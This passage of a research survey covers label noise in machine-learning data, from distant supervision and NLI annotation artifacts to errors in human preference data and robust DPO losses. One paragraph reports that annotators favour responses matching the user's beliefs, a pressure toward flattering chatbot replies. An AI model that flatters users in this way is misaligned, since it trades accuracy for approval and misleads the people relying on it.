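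Riedel, Yao and McCallum (2010), in *Modeling Relations and Their Mentions without Labeled Text*, measured how often the rule fails. They sampled 100 sentences for each of three relations and checked whether each one stated the fact. In the *New York Times*, 38% of the sentences for nationality, 35% for place of birth and 20% for "contains" did not, an average of 31%. In Wikipedia the figures were 20%, 20% and 10%. (The paper gives the Wikipedia average as about 13%, but these figures average nearly 17%.) The gap makes sense because Freebase took many of its facts from Wikipedia, whose articles tend to state them outright. A newspaper mentions a politician and her country together because of something she did there.

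A classifier can sometimes tolerate a 31% error rate if the errors are random, but these errors depended on how the sentence was worded. Founders of companies are often described as directors, so the rule labelled many sentences of the form "X, a director of Y" as examples of "founded", and the classifier learned to treat "director of" as evidence of founding. Only 45 of its 100 most confident answers for "founded" were right, and most of the mistakes came from phrases like "director of". A larger newspaper archive would have added more sentences with the same labelling error.

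Riedel and colleagues addressed this by weakening the rule. They assumed only that at least one of the sentences mentioning a linked pair states the fact, and had the model infer which. Precision rose from 45% to 72% on "founded", and from 87% to 91% over the 1,000 most confident answers for all relations. The weaker rule doesn't help when a pair appears together in only one sentence, because that sentence must then count as stating the fact, even if it says "director of".

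Freebase also caused the opposite error. It was far from complete, so the rule could mark a sentence as expressing no relation when it stated a true fact. When Riedel and colleagues scored their system against held-out Freebase facts, its precision looked much lower than when people judged the answers, because many of the supposed mistakes were true. Ritter, Zettlemoyer and colleagues therefore built a model that allows for facts missing from the database or the text, in *Modeling Missing Data in Distant Supervision for Information Extraction*.

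Human checking did not eliminate missing labels. For DocRED, a 2019 collection of Wikipedia documents, annotators revised facts that a database and a model had proposed, but many facts that neither had proposed were left unlabelled. In 2022 Qingyu Tan and colleagues added the missing facts to about 4,000 documents. Models trained and tested on the revised version scored around 13 points higher on a 100-point scale.

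### Clues that annotators leave behind

Careful human labels can fail in a similar way even when almost all of them are correct. Natural language inference is the task of taking one sentence, the premise, as true and deciding whether a second, the hypothesis, must be true (entailment), can't be true (contradiction) or might be true (neutral). For SNLI, a large dataset for this task, crowd workers were shown a premise and asked to write one hypothesis of each kind.

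Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018), in *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, trained a simple text classifier on only the hypotheses from SNLI. The correct label depends on the premise, so the classifier should have scored about 34%, the share of the most common label, but it scored 67%. On MultiNLI, a later dataset with more varied text, it scored 52% to 54% against a baseline of 35%.

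The clues came from the workers' shortcuts. The quickest way to contradict a sentence is to negate it, so words like "nobody" and "no" were clues to contradiction. Workers wrote entailments by making the premise vaguer, replacing "dog" with "animal" or "beach" with "outdoors". They often added a purpose to write neutral hypotheses, which were also longer. Some of these habits may have come from the instructions, which gave "There are animals outdoors" as a sample entailment for two dogs running through a field. Mihir Parmar and colleagues reported in 2022 that workers on many later datasets had also copied patterns from the examples in their instructions.

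Gururangan and colleagues then split the SNLI test set into the questions their classifier had answered correctly without the premise (easy) and the rest (hard). The best model they tried that also saw the premise scored 86.5% overall, 93.4% on the easy questions and 72.7% on the hard ones. So a good part of its apparent skill at inference could have come from clues in the hypotheses.

The sample here is skewed, but this is not label noise as defined earlier. A hypothesis containing "nobody" usually does contradict its premise, and Gururangan and colleagues stress that the artefacts make no individual example wrong. The skew arises because a feature with no bearing on the question predicts the answer. The missing condition was therefore variety in how people wrote the examples, and half a million more sentences from the same instructions would not have supplied it. Deleting examples with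 giveaway words doesn't work well either, because removing every contradiction that contains "no" makes "no" a sign that the answer is not contradiction.

One reply was to collect examples that a trained model gets wrong. *Adversarial NLI* (2019) describes a dataset of about 163,000 such examples, on which hypothesis-only models do poorly. A RoBERTa network trained on it alone reached about 86% on MultiNLI, the same as a BERT network trained on 943,000 SNLI and MultiNLI examples. RoBERTa is the stronger network, so it's hard to say how much the careful data collection helped.

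Replacing the workers with a language model has not helped. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports that a hypothesis-only classifier trained on SNLI's human-written examples scored 72% on SNLI and 88% on examples written by GPT-4. Classifiers trained on one language model's examples also did better on other models' examples than on SNLI, which suggests that different models' examples contain similar clues.

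*Product-of-Experts Training Reduces Dataset Artifacts in Natural Language Inference* (2026) tries to correct the training instead, by pairing the main model with a hypothesis-only model and giving less weight to examples the hypothesis-only model can easily classify. Eight years after Gururangan and colleagues' paper, the hypothesis-only model's strongest clues for contradiction were still "not", "nobody", "no" and "never". The correction added only 0.2 points of accuracy on SNLI, but SNLI's test set contains the same clues, so a model gains little there by ignoring them.

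The clues can also be specific to individual writers. *Are We Modeling the Task or the Annotator?* (Geva, Goldberg and Berant, 2019) studied MultiNLI and two multiple-choice datasets, OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, using records of who wrote each example. Each dataset had a few dozen to a few hundred writers, and a handful wrote most of the examples. Telling the model who wrote each example raised accuracy from 52.2% to 56.4% on OpenBookQA and from 82.9% to 84.5% on MultiNLI. The rise on CommonsenseQA, from 53.6% to 55.3%, could have been chance. A network could often identify the most prolific writers from the text alone, though it did poorly on MultiNLI.

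Geva and colleagues next tested the models on questions by writers absent from the training data. On OpenBookQA, accuracy on five groups of unseen writers was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random split of the same size. To check whether those writers' questions were simply harder, the researchers held out one prolific writer at a time, then moved 10% to 30% of that writer's examples into the training set while keeping its size constant. Accuracy on the writer's remaining questions rose by 10 to 20 points on both question collections, so much of the difficulty had come from unfamiliar writing habits.

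On MultiNLI the same experiment changed little. MultiNLI has about 400,000 examples from 380 people, against some 5,500 from 84 people for OpenBookQA, and its work was spread more evenly among the writers. Geva and colleagues credit both size and spread, which the comparison can't separate. The result therefore doesn't show that volume was useless, but thousands of examples from five people mostly repeat those people's habits, and OpenBookQA lacked enough independent writers. Geva and colleagues recommend that different people write the training and test sets.

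### What people leave out of tags

*Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias* (Misra, Zitnick and colleagues, 2015) examined a different fault in the image tags and captions later used to build the huge vision datasets. People tag only what they find worth mentioning, so a missing tag doesn't mean that the thing is missing from the picture.

Suppose that 90% of photographed bananas are yellow, but people tag the colour on only 5% of those because everyone expects it. Suppose also that 10% of photographed cars are yellow, and people tag the colour on 60% of those. Then "yellow" appears on 4.5% of banana pictures and 6% of car pictures. A model trained to predict the tags will rate a car as more likely to be yellow than a banana, and a billion more photographs will only bring its estimates closer to those two percentages. Errors cancel only while their rate stays below one half for each kind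 of example, and here 95% of yellow bananas are in effect labelled "not yellow".

Misra and colleagues dealt with label errors by modelling the labelling process. Their algorithm estimates separately whether something is in the image and whether a person would mention it, then fits the combination to the tags. They report that it worked on COCO and on a Yahoo collection of Flickr photographs. Because the tags record only the combination, how well the algorithm separates the two estimates depends on assumptions built into the model.

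Captions also have reporting bias, because people rarely write down what a picture doesn't show. CLIP-type models are trained on plenty of captions, but few of those captions contain negations. In 2025 Kumail Alhamoud and colleagues found that these models often did no better than chance on descriptions containing a negation, such as a street with no cars. Training on millions of additional captions generated to include negations raised accuracy on their multiple-choice test by 28%.

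### Test sets that share the error

In several of these cases the usual test hid the problem, because learning the fault in the training data also raised a model's test score. SNLI's test questions had the same unintended clues to the answer as its training questions, and a random split of OpenBookQA puts questions by the same writers in both the training and test sets.

The test-set audit by Northcutt and colleagues, described in the first section, shows that this can happen even in data that researchers usually treat as clean. Most of the errors their workers confirmed were systematic mislabelling, and few involved images too poor to identify. On ImageNet's mislabelled images, larger networks reproduced the wrong labels more often than smaller ones did. The same happened on CIFAR-10, where a smaller network would overtake a larger one of the same family if the share of mislabelled images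 rose by about five percentage points.

Northcutt and colleagues offer two explanations. Larger networks may be better at learning the annotators' habits, which appear in both the training and test sets. Or researchers may have chosen the designs of newer networks partly because those designs scored well against the flawed labels. The audit can't show which explanation is right. Either way, a developer who works with noisier data than ImageNet and compares models only on the original labels could unknowingly pick the wrong model.

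Language-model developers have since found similar errors in their own tests. In 2024 Aryo Gema and colleagues rechecked 5,700 questions from MMLU, a widely used exam-style test, and estimated that 6.5% of its questions contain an error. In 2025 Joshua Vendrow and colleagues revised questions from 15 popular tests to remove wrong and ambiguous answers. On the corrected tests, leading models still failed some elementary arithmetic word problems. Those failures had been easy to mistake for errors in the answer key.

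## What kinds of error do human preference labels contain?

The failures in the last section were found because people could check the labels, such as whose face a photo shows or whether a sentence states a fact. A preference pair rarely has an answer that anyone can look up, so most published error rates for preference data measure how often two judges disagree.

### What the published error rates measure

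The most quoted figure comes from Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), who write in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* that 19% to 37% of crowd workers' preferences are noisy, meaning that they disagree with the ground truth, such as a domain expert's choice. They took the range from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* by Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), who had people compare chatbots' answers to the MT-Bench test questions. When neither of two people called a tie, they chose different winners 19% of the time. When a tie counted as a third possible answer, they disagreed 37% of the time. Both figures measure disagreement between voters, since nobody had compared the votes with a correct answer. The voters also weren't ordinary crowd workers, since Zheng and colleagues describe them as experts.

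The same compilation by Gao and colleagues lists a noise rate of 15% to 34% for language models that judge MT-Bench answers. The 15% comes from GPT-4, which agreed with the human voters 85% of the time. These rates therefore treat the human votes as correct, although the previous row of the compilation lists people's votes as labels that may be wrong.

The disagreement rate also differs from the error rate. If two annotators each make random errors at rate e, they disagree when exactly one of them is wrong, which happens with probability 2e(1 − e). If they disagree 19% of the time, each is therefore wrong about 11% of the time. The table applies this formula to MT-Bench and to three datasets for which OpenAI or Anthropic reported agreement. The OpenAI datasets are its 2020 comparisons of Reddit summaries and the 2022 comparisons used to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. The Anthropic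 dataset is HH-RLHF, its 2022 comparisons of chatbot replies for helpfulness and harmlessness.

| Dataset | Who was compared | Agreement | Error rate per person, if errors are independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench, ties excluded | Voters with each other | 81% | 11% |
| Reddit summaries | Contractors with OpenAI researchers | 77% | 13% |
| Reddit summaries | OpenAI researchers with each other | 73% | 16% |
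| InstructGPT | Contractors with each other | 73% | 16% |
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers with Anthropic researchers | 63% | 25% |

The error rates in the last column are accurate only if annotators make mistakes independently. The two invented datasets from the section on averaging both have 22% wrong labels, but two annotators would agree on 66% of pairs in the random-flip set and 77% in the length-bias set, where shared mistakes count as agreement. The formula would therefore put the length-bias set's error rate at 13%.

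### The estimate that 39% of HH-RLHF is mislabelled

Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Optimal Transport for LLM Reward Modeling from Noisy Preference*, estimated label noise with software instead of a second human judge. They ran Cleanlab, which flags labels that a trained model rates as unlikely, on five datasets. It flagged 125,334 of 321,600 samples (39%) in HH-RLHF and 48% of SHP, which infers preferences from Reddit upvotes. In three datasets that rate each response separately, it flagged between 1.4% and 6.1%. Northcutt and colleagues had people review the image labels that the same kind of algorithm flagged, whereas Pan and colleagues report the flagged share itself as the estimated noise rate.

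The 39% is probably too high. HH-RLHF's training set has about 161,000 pairs, half the number of samples in the count, so the tool apparently treated each response as a separate example labelled good or bad. It would then tend to flag a poor reply that beat a worse one as mislabelled, even though the annotator was right. This would also explain why the tool flagged so much in the two datasets built from comparisons and so little in the three built from ratings.

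In 2024 Min-Hsuan Yeh and colleagues got a lower figure by checking HH-RLHF against a committee of reward models. On more than a quarter of the pairs, few or none of the models agreed with the human label. This figure also depends on which models were in the committee and what data they were trained on.

A model used as a judge also introduces its own errors. Zheng and colleagues found that language models favoured answers because of their position, because they were longer, or because the judging model had written them. A judge that favours long answers, as the annotators do, will approve labels that are wrong because of length, while a judge with a bias the annotators lack will flag correct labels.

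### Slips and inattention

Some wrong labels come from people who misread a response, clicked the wrong button or stopped paying attention. Asking the same person to label the same pair twice is the most direct way to find these errors, but the common preference datasets almost never include repeat labels.

PRISM, in which people score chatbot replies from 1 to 100, contains some accidental repeats. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, found 44 cases in which one person had scored the same reply from the same model at least 15 points apart. One participant gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100. Another gave scores of 47 and 1 to a reply that repeated the question word for word, and presumably read it properly only once.

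Ghafouri and colleagues attributed four of the 44 cases to such confusion about the task. They classed 25 as "non-attitudes", where the person had no opinion to report, as with the greeting, and 14 as opinions that people made up on the spot from whatever seemed relevant. They judged the one remaining case to be a real but unsettled view. They acknowledge that this sorting was a matter of interpretation, and because they examined only conflicting scores, their study doesn't measure how often people contradict themselves.

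MT-Bench provides a second piece of evidence. Zheng and colleagues report that when people who had disagreed with GPT-4 read its judgment, they found it reasonable in 75% of cases and were willing to change their own vote in 34%. Some of those votes must have been slips or weakly held. Others may have been right, and the voters were swayed by a fluent explanation.

Careless mistakes are close to random, so collecting more labels should average most of them out. The exception is when annotators stop reading and rely on a shortcut. Shuffling the order of the responses corrects for a habit of choosing the first one, but not for a habit of choosing whichever looks more thorough, which biases the labels toward longer responses.

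### Close calls

People also make more mistakes when the two responses are nearly equally good. Gao and colleagues simulate this with a variant of the Bradley-Terry formula, in which an annotator picks the better response with probability sigmoid(gap / γ). The gap is the difference in gold reward, the score that the experiment treats as the truth, and a larger γ means a less reliable annotator. In their experiment with Reddit summaries, a γ of 0.9 made 20% of labels wrong. With that γ, the formula gives an error rate of 44% for a gap of 0.2, 25% for a gap of 1 and 3% for a gap of 3.

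Real votes show a similar pattern. Zheng and colleagues found that GPT-4 and people agreed about 70% of the time when the two chatbots were evenly matched, and nearly always when one was far stronger. These results are weaker evidence about individual pairs of answers, because a strong chatbot sometimes gives a bad reply.

Mistakes concentrated on close calls are the kind of uneven error that Menon and colleagues thought typical of human labelling and fairly harmless. Choosing the worse of two almost equal responses is also a small mistake, so a dataset could have a high error rate made up mostly of small mistakes. For example, a developer who collects pairs by asking one model the same question twice will get many close calls.

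Xu, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *When Human Preferences Flip*, allow for uneven errors in training by estimating the probability that each pair's label is flipped. They base the estimate on the responses' lengths and the difference in length, how predictable the text is to a language model, and the gap between the responses' estimated rewards. They chose these features because earlier work suggested that they affect how hard a pair is to judge, so the list is a hypothesis about where errors fall. None of the features depends on which response the annotator picked, so the model can represent annotators who err more often when one response is much longer, but not annotators who err towards the longer one.

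### Leanings that most annotators share

*Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists a preference for long answers among the common sources of error in preference data, but doesn't say how large these errors are. Measurements of them are scattered, and most date from 2023 and 2024.

The simplest test for a length preference is to count how often people chose the longer response. In 2023 Prasann Singhal and colleagues found that always picking the longer answer matched 56% of the human choices in OpenAI's WebGPT comparisons, where people judged answers that cited web sources. In AlpacaEval, a Stanford project of the same year, crowd workers preferred the longer response about 64% of the time and a response containing a list about 60% of the time. These figures don't separate habit from good judgment, because a longer answer may contain more useful information and a list may be easier to follow.

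In 2023, Minghao Wu and Alham Fikri Aji had GPT-4 write several versions of its answers to 40 questions, deliberately making some factually wrong, some very short and some in a language learner's English. Judges, who included crowd workers, rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or ungrammatical. These ratings are clear labelling errors for anyone who wants a reward model to value accuracy, although 40 questions is a small sample.

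Tom Hosking, Phil Blunsom and Max Bartolo found that crowd workers missed more factual errors in answers that sounded confident. They instructed language models to answer more or less assertively, asked crowd workers to mark the errors, and checked the marks against careful annotations of their own. In 2024 Kaitlyn Zhou and colleagues found that annotators in existing preference data tended to mark down responses that expressed uncertainty.

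The best evidence that annotators favour responses that agree with the user comes from HH-RLHF. In 2023 Mrinank Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic took 15,000 pairs from its helpfulness part and had a language model label how the two responses differed on features such as "truthful", "authoritative" and "matches the user's beliefs". A regression on these features predicted about 71% of held-out human choices, roughly as well as a large reward model trained on the same data. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors. With the other features equal, a single feature changed a response's chance of being preferred by up to about six percentage points. The annotators also rewarded truthfulness, so the data didn't generally favour agreement over accuracy.

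More recent experiments support this. In 2025 Myra Cheng and colleagues studied about 1,600 people who discussed personal conflicts with a chatbot, and found that they gave higher quality ratings to replies that took their side. These people were judging advice about their own conflicts, though, and paid annotators usually have less at stake.

Six points is small next to an error rate of 20% or more. On an evenly matched pair, it moves the vote from 50% to 56%, which is a score difference of 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry model. If the better response would otherwise win 70 to 30, a leaning of this size towards the other response cuts its lead to about 65 to 35. The leaning therefore reverses the majority only on close calls, and a dataset can contain it without looking noisy. The length habit in the invented example, which reverses 70% of a person's conflict pairs, is far larger than any leaning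 in these studies. But several leanings often favour the same response. A long, well-formatted, confident answer that agrees with the user benefits from all of them, and nobody seems to have measured how often such an answer beats a better one that is short and hesitant.

### Real disagreement

Two careful annotators can prefer different responses because they want different things. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator, emotionally supportive to another and practical to a third. They describe a neutral reply, to a question about whether Kanye West is a good role model, that a reader could reasonably find balanced or evasive. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a detailed answer that one user prefers and another finds too long.

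In 2024 Michael Zhang and colleagues sorted disagreements in two preference datasets where several people had labelled each pair of responses. They traced most of the disagreements to vague prompts, different tastes in style and differing views on when a chatbot should refuse. Labels that differ for these reasons aren't wrong, so more careful annotation won't remove the disagreement. When annotators disagreed, standard reward models still tended to score one response clearly higher, as if the annotators had agreed.

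A developer can't tell from a split vote alone whether two responses are equally good or whether half the annotators strongly prefer each one. Error-detection tools make this worse because they treat a minority's labels as mistakes. Deleting labels that a model rates as unlikely may therefore remove the minority's view along with the real errors.

### Inconsistent raters and harm ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues also claim that inconsistency is systematic, with less consistent raters tending to give lower harm scores. They studied PluriHarms, in which 100 people rated the harmfulness of various prompts from 0 to 100. For each rater, they divided the variation in scores among prompts on one theme, such as self-harm, by the variation among random sets of that rater's scores, counting a low ratio as consistent. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on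 average than the other half, and the correlation between inconsistency and harm score was −0.65. If inconsistency were only random noise, the two halves should have had similar averages.

The correlation has another possible explanation, because the prompts within a theme differ. A rater who gives a mild question about self-harm a 30 and a dangerous one a 90 varies more than a rater who gives both a 95. The first rater counts as inconsistent under this measure and also has a lower average. Part of the correlation may therefore reflect strictness rather than instability.

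Ghafouri and colleagues simulated a small annotation budget by repeatedly drawing five raters per prompt and taking the majority verdict, harmful or not. Their appendix reports that, compared with drawing from all raters, drawing only from the consistent half changed the verdict for 17 of the 150 prompts in PluriHarms (11%), and drawing only from the inconsistent half changed it for 11. The paper's headline figure, that filtering out inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of verdicts, appears to combine the two filters, since all 28 changes are 18.7% of the prompts. Any random half of the raters would also change some verdicts, and the paper doesn't report how many. The ratings also concern single prompts, so the result may not carry over to choices between two responses, and Ghafouri and colleagues say it is an open question whether such filtering would improve a reward model.

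Their rewording test is more telling. They found three pairs of prompts in PluriHarms that made the same request in different words. In about 17% of cases, a rater's scores for the two versions differed by more than 30 points. For two questions about finding weaknesses in software, 22% of raters changed their score by that much, but the averages were 48 and 49, so the changes cancelled out. For two requests to disable a nuclear reactor's safety systems, 24% of raters changed their score by that much, and the averages were 80 and 65 because the changes went mainly in one direction. One researcher decided which prompts were equivalent, and a reader could argue that "ignoring alarms" sounds worse than suppressing a shutdown mechanism.

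### The rater's state during annotation

Even one annotator's standards may shift during the work. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that annotators who work for a long time under stress, or with distressing material, may come to prefer replies that offer immediate and unconditional emotional support. If many annotators worked under the same conditions, their standards would shift in the same direction.

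In their example, a fifth of the labels come from raters in this state, who are 15 points more likely to choose the supportive reply. This shifts the overall vote by 0.2 × 15 = 3 points, from 50% to 53%, however many raters the company hires. Shared conditions also reduce the information in the labels. For raters in groups of n whose judgments have a correlation of ρ within each group, the usual formula divides the sample size by 1 + (n − 1)ρ. With groups of 200 and a correlation of 0.1, a thousand raters provide as much information as about 48 independent ones. The correlation affects how precisely the shift can be estimated, but not its size.

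The proposal has no data behind it yet. All the numbers above are illustrative, and Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk state that nobody has directly measured the correlation among preference raters. The documented cases of psychological strain come mostly from content moderation, which is a different job. Only one of their five predictions, that the preference for validating replies grows with exposure, directly concerns raters, and testing it requires records that the companies hold. Their planned pilot study would measure the emotional style of three versions of Tulu 3, an open language model whose preference training relied on ratings by GPT-4o. The pilot could show whether their measures of style work, but not whether tired or distressed people label differently.

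A company with timestamps and rater identities could test this hypothesis directly by checking whether preferences drift within a session or after a run of distressing prompts, and whether the drift remains after accounting for topic, model version and changes in the instructions. If preferences stayed stable, the hypothesis would lose much of its support.

### How much of the error is shared?

Separating shared errors from random ones would require many independent votes on each pair, plus a reference answer from people with time to check facts. In the invented datasets, replacing one vote per pair with a majority of eleven would cut the error rate from 22% to about 2% if the errors were random flips, but only to about 18% if annotators shared the length bias. The test works only for pairs that have a better answer under an agreed standard, so the developer would first have to set aside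 cases of real disagreement.

Other tests are cheaper but reveal less. Showing the same annotator some pairs twice separates slips from stable opinions, and Ghafouri and colleagues estimate that repeating 5% of a $5,000 annotation job would cost $250. But repetition doesn't detect consistent biases, such as always preferring the longer answer. Another test is to edit a response to be longer or more confident without changing its content, then show the versions to different people. This measures one bias at a time and finds only the biases that somebody thought to test.

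The operators of Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors vote between anonymous chatbots, came closest to a reference check in 2024. They asked experts to judge a sample of the same pairs and let them look things up. The visitors agreed with the experts on 72% to 83% of pairs, and the experts agreed with each other on 79% to 90%. There were too few judges per pair to tell whether different visitors tended to err on the same pairs. No published study appears to have run the full test on HH-RLHF or any other large preference dataset, so it is unknown what proportion of their errors more labels would cancel.

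## Does training on preference data tolerate random errors?

If the errors in preference labels were purely random, they should average out in training, as random errors in digit labels and hashtags did. Researchers can test this by flipping a known share of labels they treat as correct and training on the result. Such tests show the best case, because annotators make at least some of the same errors, and those don't average out.

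### Flipped labels in summaries and dialogue

Gao and colleagues tested two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying as a helpful chatbot. For each task they trained a large model on human preference pairs (93,000 for summaries, 161,000 for dialogue) and used its scores as the gold reward. A much smaller language model then wrote eight responses to each prompt, and the researchers grouped these into four pairs. They labelled each pair according to the gold reward, with a controlled share of errors, and trained the small model on those labels.

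The training method was direct preference optimisation (DPO), which skips the separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly, making preferred responses more probable and rejected ones less so. It uses the Bradley-Terry formula, with a response's score defined as the change in its log-probability since training began, multiplied by a constant, β. Gao and colleagues measured the win rate, the share of test prompts on which the trained model's response scored higher on the gold reward than the original model's. A win rate of 50% means training brought no improvement by this measure.

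Below a noise rate of 30%, adding ten points of noise lowered the win rate by less than ten points. Above 40%, it lowered the win rate by 20 to 30 points. Training still helped slightly at 45% noise but did harm at 50%, where the labels contain no information. This fits the earlier calculation, in which the number of noisy labels needed to match one clean label rises ever more steeply as noise approaches 50%.

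Later experiments also found small losses at moderate noise. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) trained a model with 2.8 billion parameters by DPO on HH-RLHF. Its accuracy at picking the preferred response was 63.3% with no added label flips, 62.9% with 20% of labels flipped and 57.0% with 40% flipped. Guessing would score 50%, so flipping 40% of the labels removed about half the model's margin over chance. In *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026), reward models scored 80.4% on RewardBench when a quarter of the training labels were random, 75.7% when half were and 72.2% when three-quarters were. A random label is right about half the time, so the flip rates were roughly 12%, 25% and 37%.

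Gao and colleagues also tried to reduce the damage. Holding the model closer to its starting point or using more dropout didn't help and sometimes made the results worse. Dropping every pair whose gold scores were less than about 1.4 apart removed more than half the data, but still improved the results when errors clustered on pairs with similar scores. It didn't improve them when errors fell evenly on all pairs. A developer couldn't copy this filter exactly, because it used the gold reward itself.

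### Three generators with the same symmetry

Gao and colleagues conclude that the drop in performance depends on the noise rate, not the type of noise. They found similar drops from three ways of generating noise at equal noise rates. The first flipped every label with the same probability. The second was the sigmoid rule from the last section, which errs mostly when two responses have similar gold rewards. The third added normally distributed noise to each response's gold reward and picked the response with the higher total.

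The sigmoid and bell-curve generators have error rates that fall along almost identical curves as the gap in gold reward grows. To reach a given noise rate, Gao and colleagues had to set the bell curve's width to 1.6 to 1.8 times the sigmoid's, and this ratio hardly changed between noise rates of 5% and 45%. The experiment therefore in effect compared two kinds of noise, flips spread evenly across pairs and errors concentrated on close calls.

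More importantly, the generators favour only the gold reward, with no bias towards longer or more confident responses. As long as the overall noise rate is below 50%, each one picks the better response more than half the time on every pair. Gao and colleagues describe the bell-curve generator as a simulation of reward models that fail to match human preferences, but its mistakes are random, whereas a real reward model's mistakes depend on what the response contains.

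The finding holds for errors that are symmetric around the truth, where in theory the majority label is always right. It doesn't extend to systematic errors. In *Learning Where It Matters*, label flips that depended on length did more damage at a 10% rate than uniform flips did at 40%. The gold reward also came from a model trained on people's choices, so any habit those people shared counted as correct.

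### How flips compress the scores

Because random flips shrink the better response's lead, they also compress the scores in a Bradley-Terry model. The difference between two scores equals the log-odds ln(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability that the better response wins. If a share e of the labels flips at random, even an unbeatable response wins only a share 1 − e of the recorded votes. The recorded log-odds therefore cannot exceed:

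ln((1 − e) / e)

The score difference that the recorded votes imply cannot exceed 2.20 at a flip rate of 10%, 1.10 at 25% and 0.41 at 40%. The table shows the difference they would imply even with unlimited data.

| True score difference | 10% flipped | 25% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 2 | 1.42 | 0.80 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 1.83 | 0.98 | 0.37 |
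| 5 | 2.14 | 1.08 | 0.40 |

If a fraction e of preference labels are flipped at random, small differences in estimated reward shrink to about 1 − 2e times their true size, and large ones shrink proportionally much more. At a flip rate of 25%, a response that is three points worse than another looks almost the same as one that is five points worse. A reward model trained on such labels would penalise a poor answer and a disastrous one about equally.

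Compression also limits how far DPO can move a model. In the generator with even flips, the gold reward always picks the better response before any flip, so the limit is the same for close pairs as for clear ones. If the original model is equally likely to write either of two responses, DPO with unlimited data would make the better one ((1 − e) / e)^(1/β) times as likely as the worse one, where e is the flip rate. Gao and colleagues set β to 0.5, which gives 81 times at a 10% flip rate, 9 times at 25%, 2.25 times at 40% and 1.5 times at 45%. This would help explain why the win rate fell slowly at first and then steeply. It would also explain why holding the model closer to its starting point didn't help, since the noise was already keeping it close.

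With only two responses, compression doesn't change the ranking, because every entry in the table is positive. With more responses, the ranking also stays the same if annotators compare every pair equally often. The Bradley-Terry model then ranks responses by their total number of wins, and a better response wins more often than a worse one against every rival, with or without flips.

Random label errors can reverse a ranking when responses are compared with different rivals. Suppose responses A, B, M and Z deserve scores of 5, 4, 2 and 0, and a quarter of the labels flip. Annotators compare only A with Z, B with M, and M with Z. A model fitted to the votes places A 1.08 above Z, M 0.80 above Z and B 0.80 above M. That puts B 1.60 above Z, and so above A, and more votes on the same pairs won't change the order. Real preference data usually has only a pair or two per prompt, so a reward model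 has to carry its scores over from one prompt to another. A style of answer compared mostly with terrible answers could then get less credit than one compared with decent answers. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happens.

### Why robust losses gain so little

Several groups have designed training losses to withstand flipped labels. Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, used symmetric losses, in which the loss for a label and the loss for its opposite always add up to a constant K. Write z for the score difference in favour of the labelled winner. With a flip rate of e, the average loss on noisy labels is:

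(1 − e) × loss(z) + e × loss(−z) = (1 − 2e) × loss(z) + eK

Random flips scale a symmetric loss and add a constant, so the scores that minimise it on clean labels also minimise it on noisy ones. The ordinary logistic loss is not symmetric. It keeps growing as the model contradicts a label more confidently, so a few confident contradictions can dominate training. The sigmoid loss, 1 / (1 + e^z), where e is the base of natural logarithms, is symmetric and never exceeds 1.

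Symmetric losses recover only the order of the responses, not how much better one is than another. Nishimori and colleagues prove that the right order is enough for the trained model to improve on its starting point. But that is a weak guarantee, and a developer would also like to know how large the differences are.

The losses were tested on 20,000 pairs from HH-RLHF and 20,000 from UltraFeedback, a dataset in which GPT-4 rated the responses. A model with three billion parameters trained for one pass over the pairs, and GPT-4o-mini judged whether its responses were more helpful than reference responses.

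| Training loss | HH-RLHF, no flips | HH-RLHF, 40% flipped | UltraFeedback, no flips | UltraFeedback, 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard DPO | 84.5% | 79.6% | 60.3% | 55.5% |
| Corrected for the true flip rate | 84.4% | 79.7% | 60.4% | 55.2% |
| Sigmoid (symmetric) | 85.8% | 82.1% | 63.3% | 60.7% |

Standard training lost only about five points on either dataset. The corrected loss, an adaptation of Natarajan and colleagues' method to DPO, made almost no difference even though the experimenters supplied the exact flip rate. The sigmoid loss did better, but it was already ahead with no labels flipped. Its lead grew by 1.2 points on HH-RLHF and 2.2 points on UltraFeedback when 40% of the labels were flipped.

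The theory predicts small gains because ordinary training on randomly flipped labels already moves towards roughly the right ranking. A corrected loss can undo the compression of score differences, but it can't restore the information that the flips destroyed. Robust losses mainly help by stopping a network from memorising wrong labels, and a network that sees each pair once has little chance to memorise them.

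The same researchers ran a test where memorisation was possible. They trained a small network for 100 passes on 10,000 pairs of handwritten digits, with the larger digit as the correct choice. At a 30% flip rate, accuracy was 66.2% with the logistic loss and 82.2% with the best symmetric loss. With clean labels, the gap was 2.4 points.

Other results suggest less tolerance of random errors. *CompassDPO* (2026) reports that standard DPO was highly sensitive to random flips of up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, and that robust losses slowed the decline without preventing it. Xu and colleagues found much the same when the chance of a flip depended on the example. Win rates also depend on the opponent. Nishimori and colleagues compared their models with reference responses, and some of the models' success must come from their earlier training on the chosen responses alone. *Reliability-Weighted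 Direct Preference Optimization* (2026) compared models trained on noisy labels with one trained on clean labels, and in the worst case the model trained on noisy labels won only 34.5% of the time.

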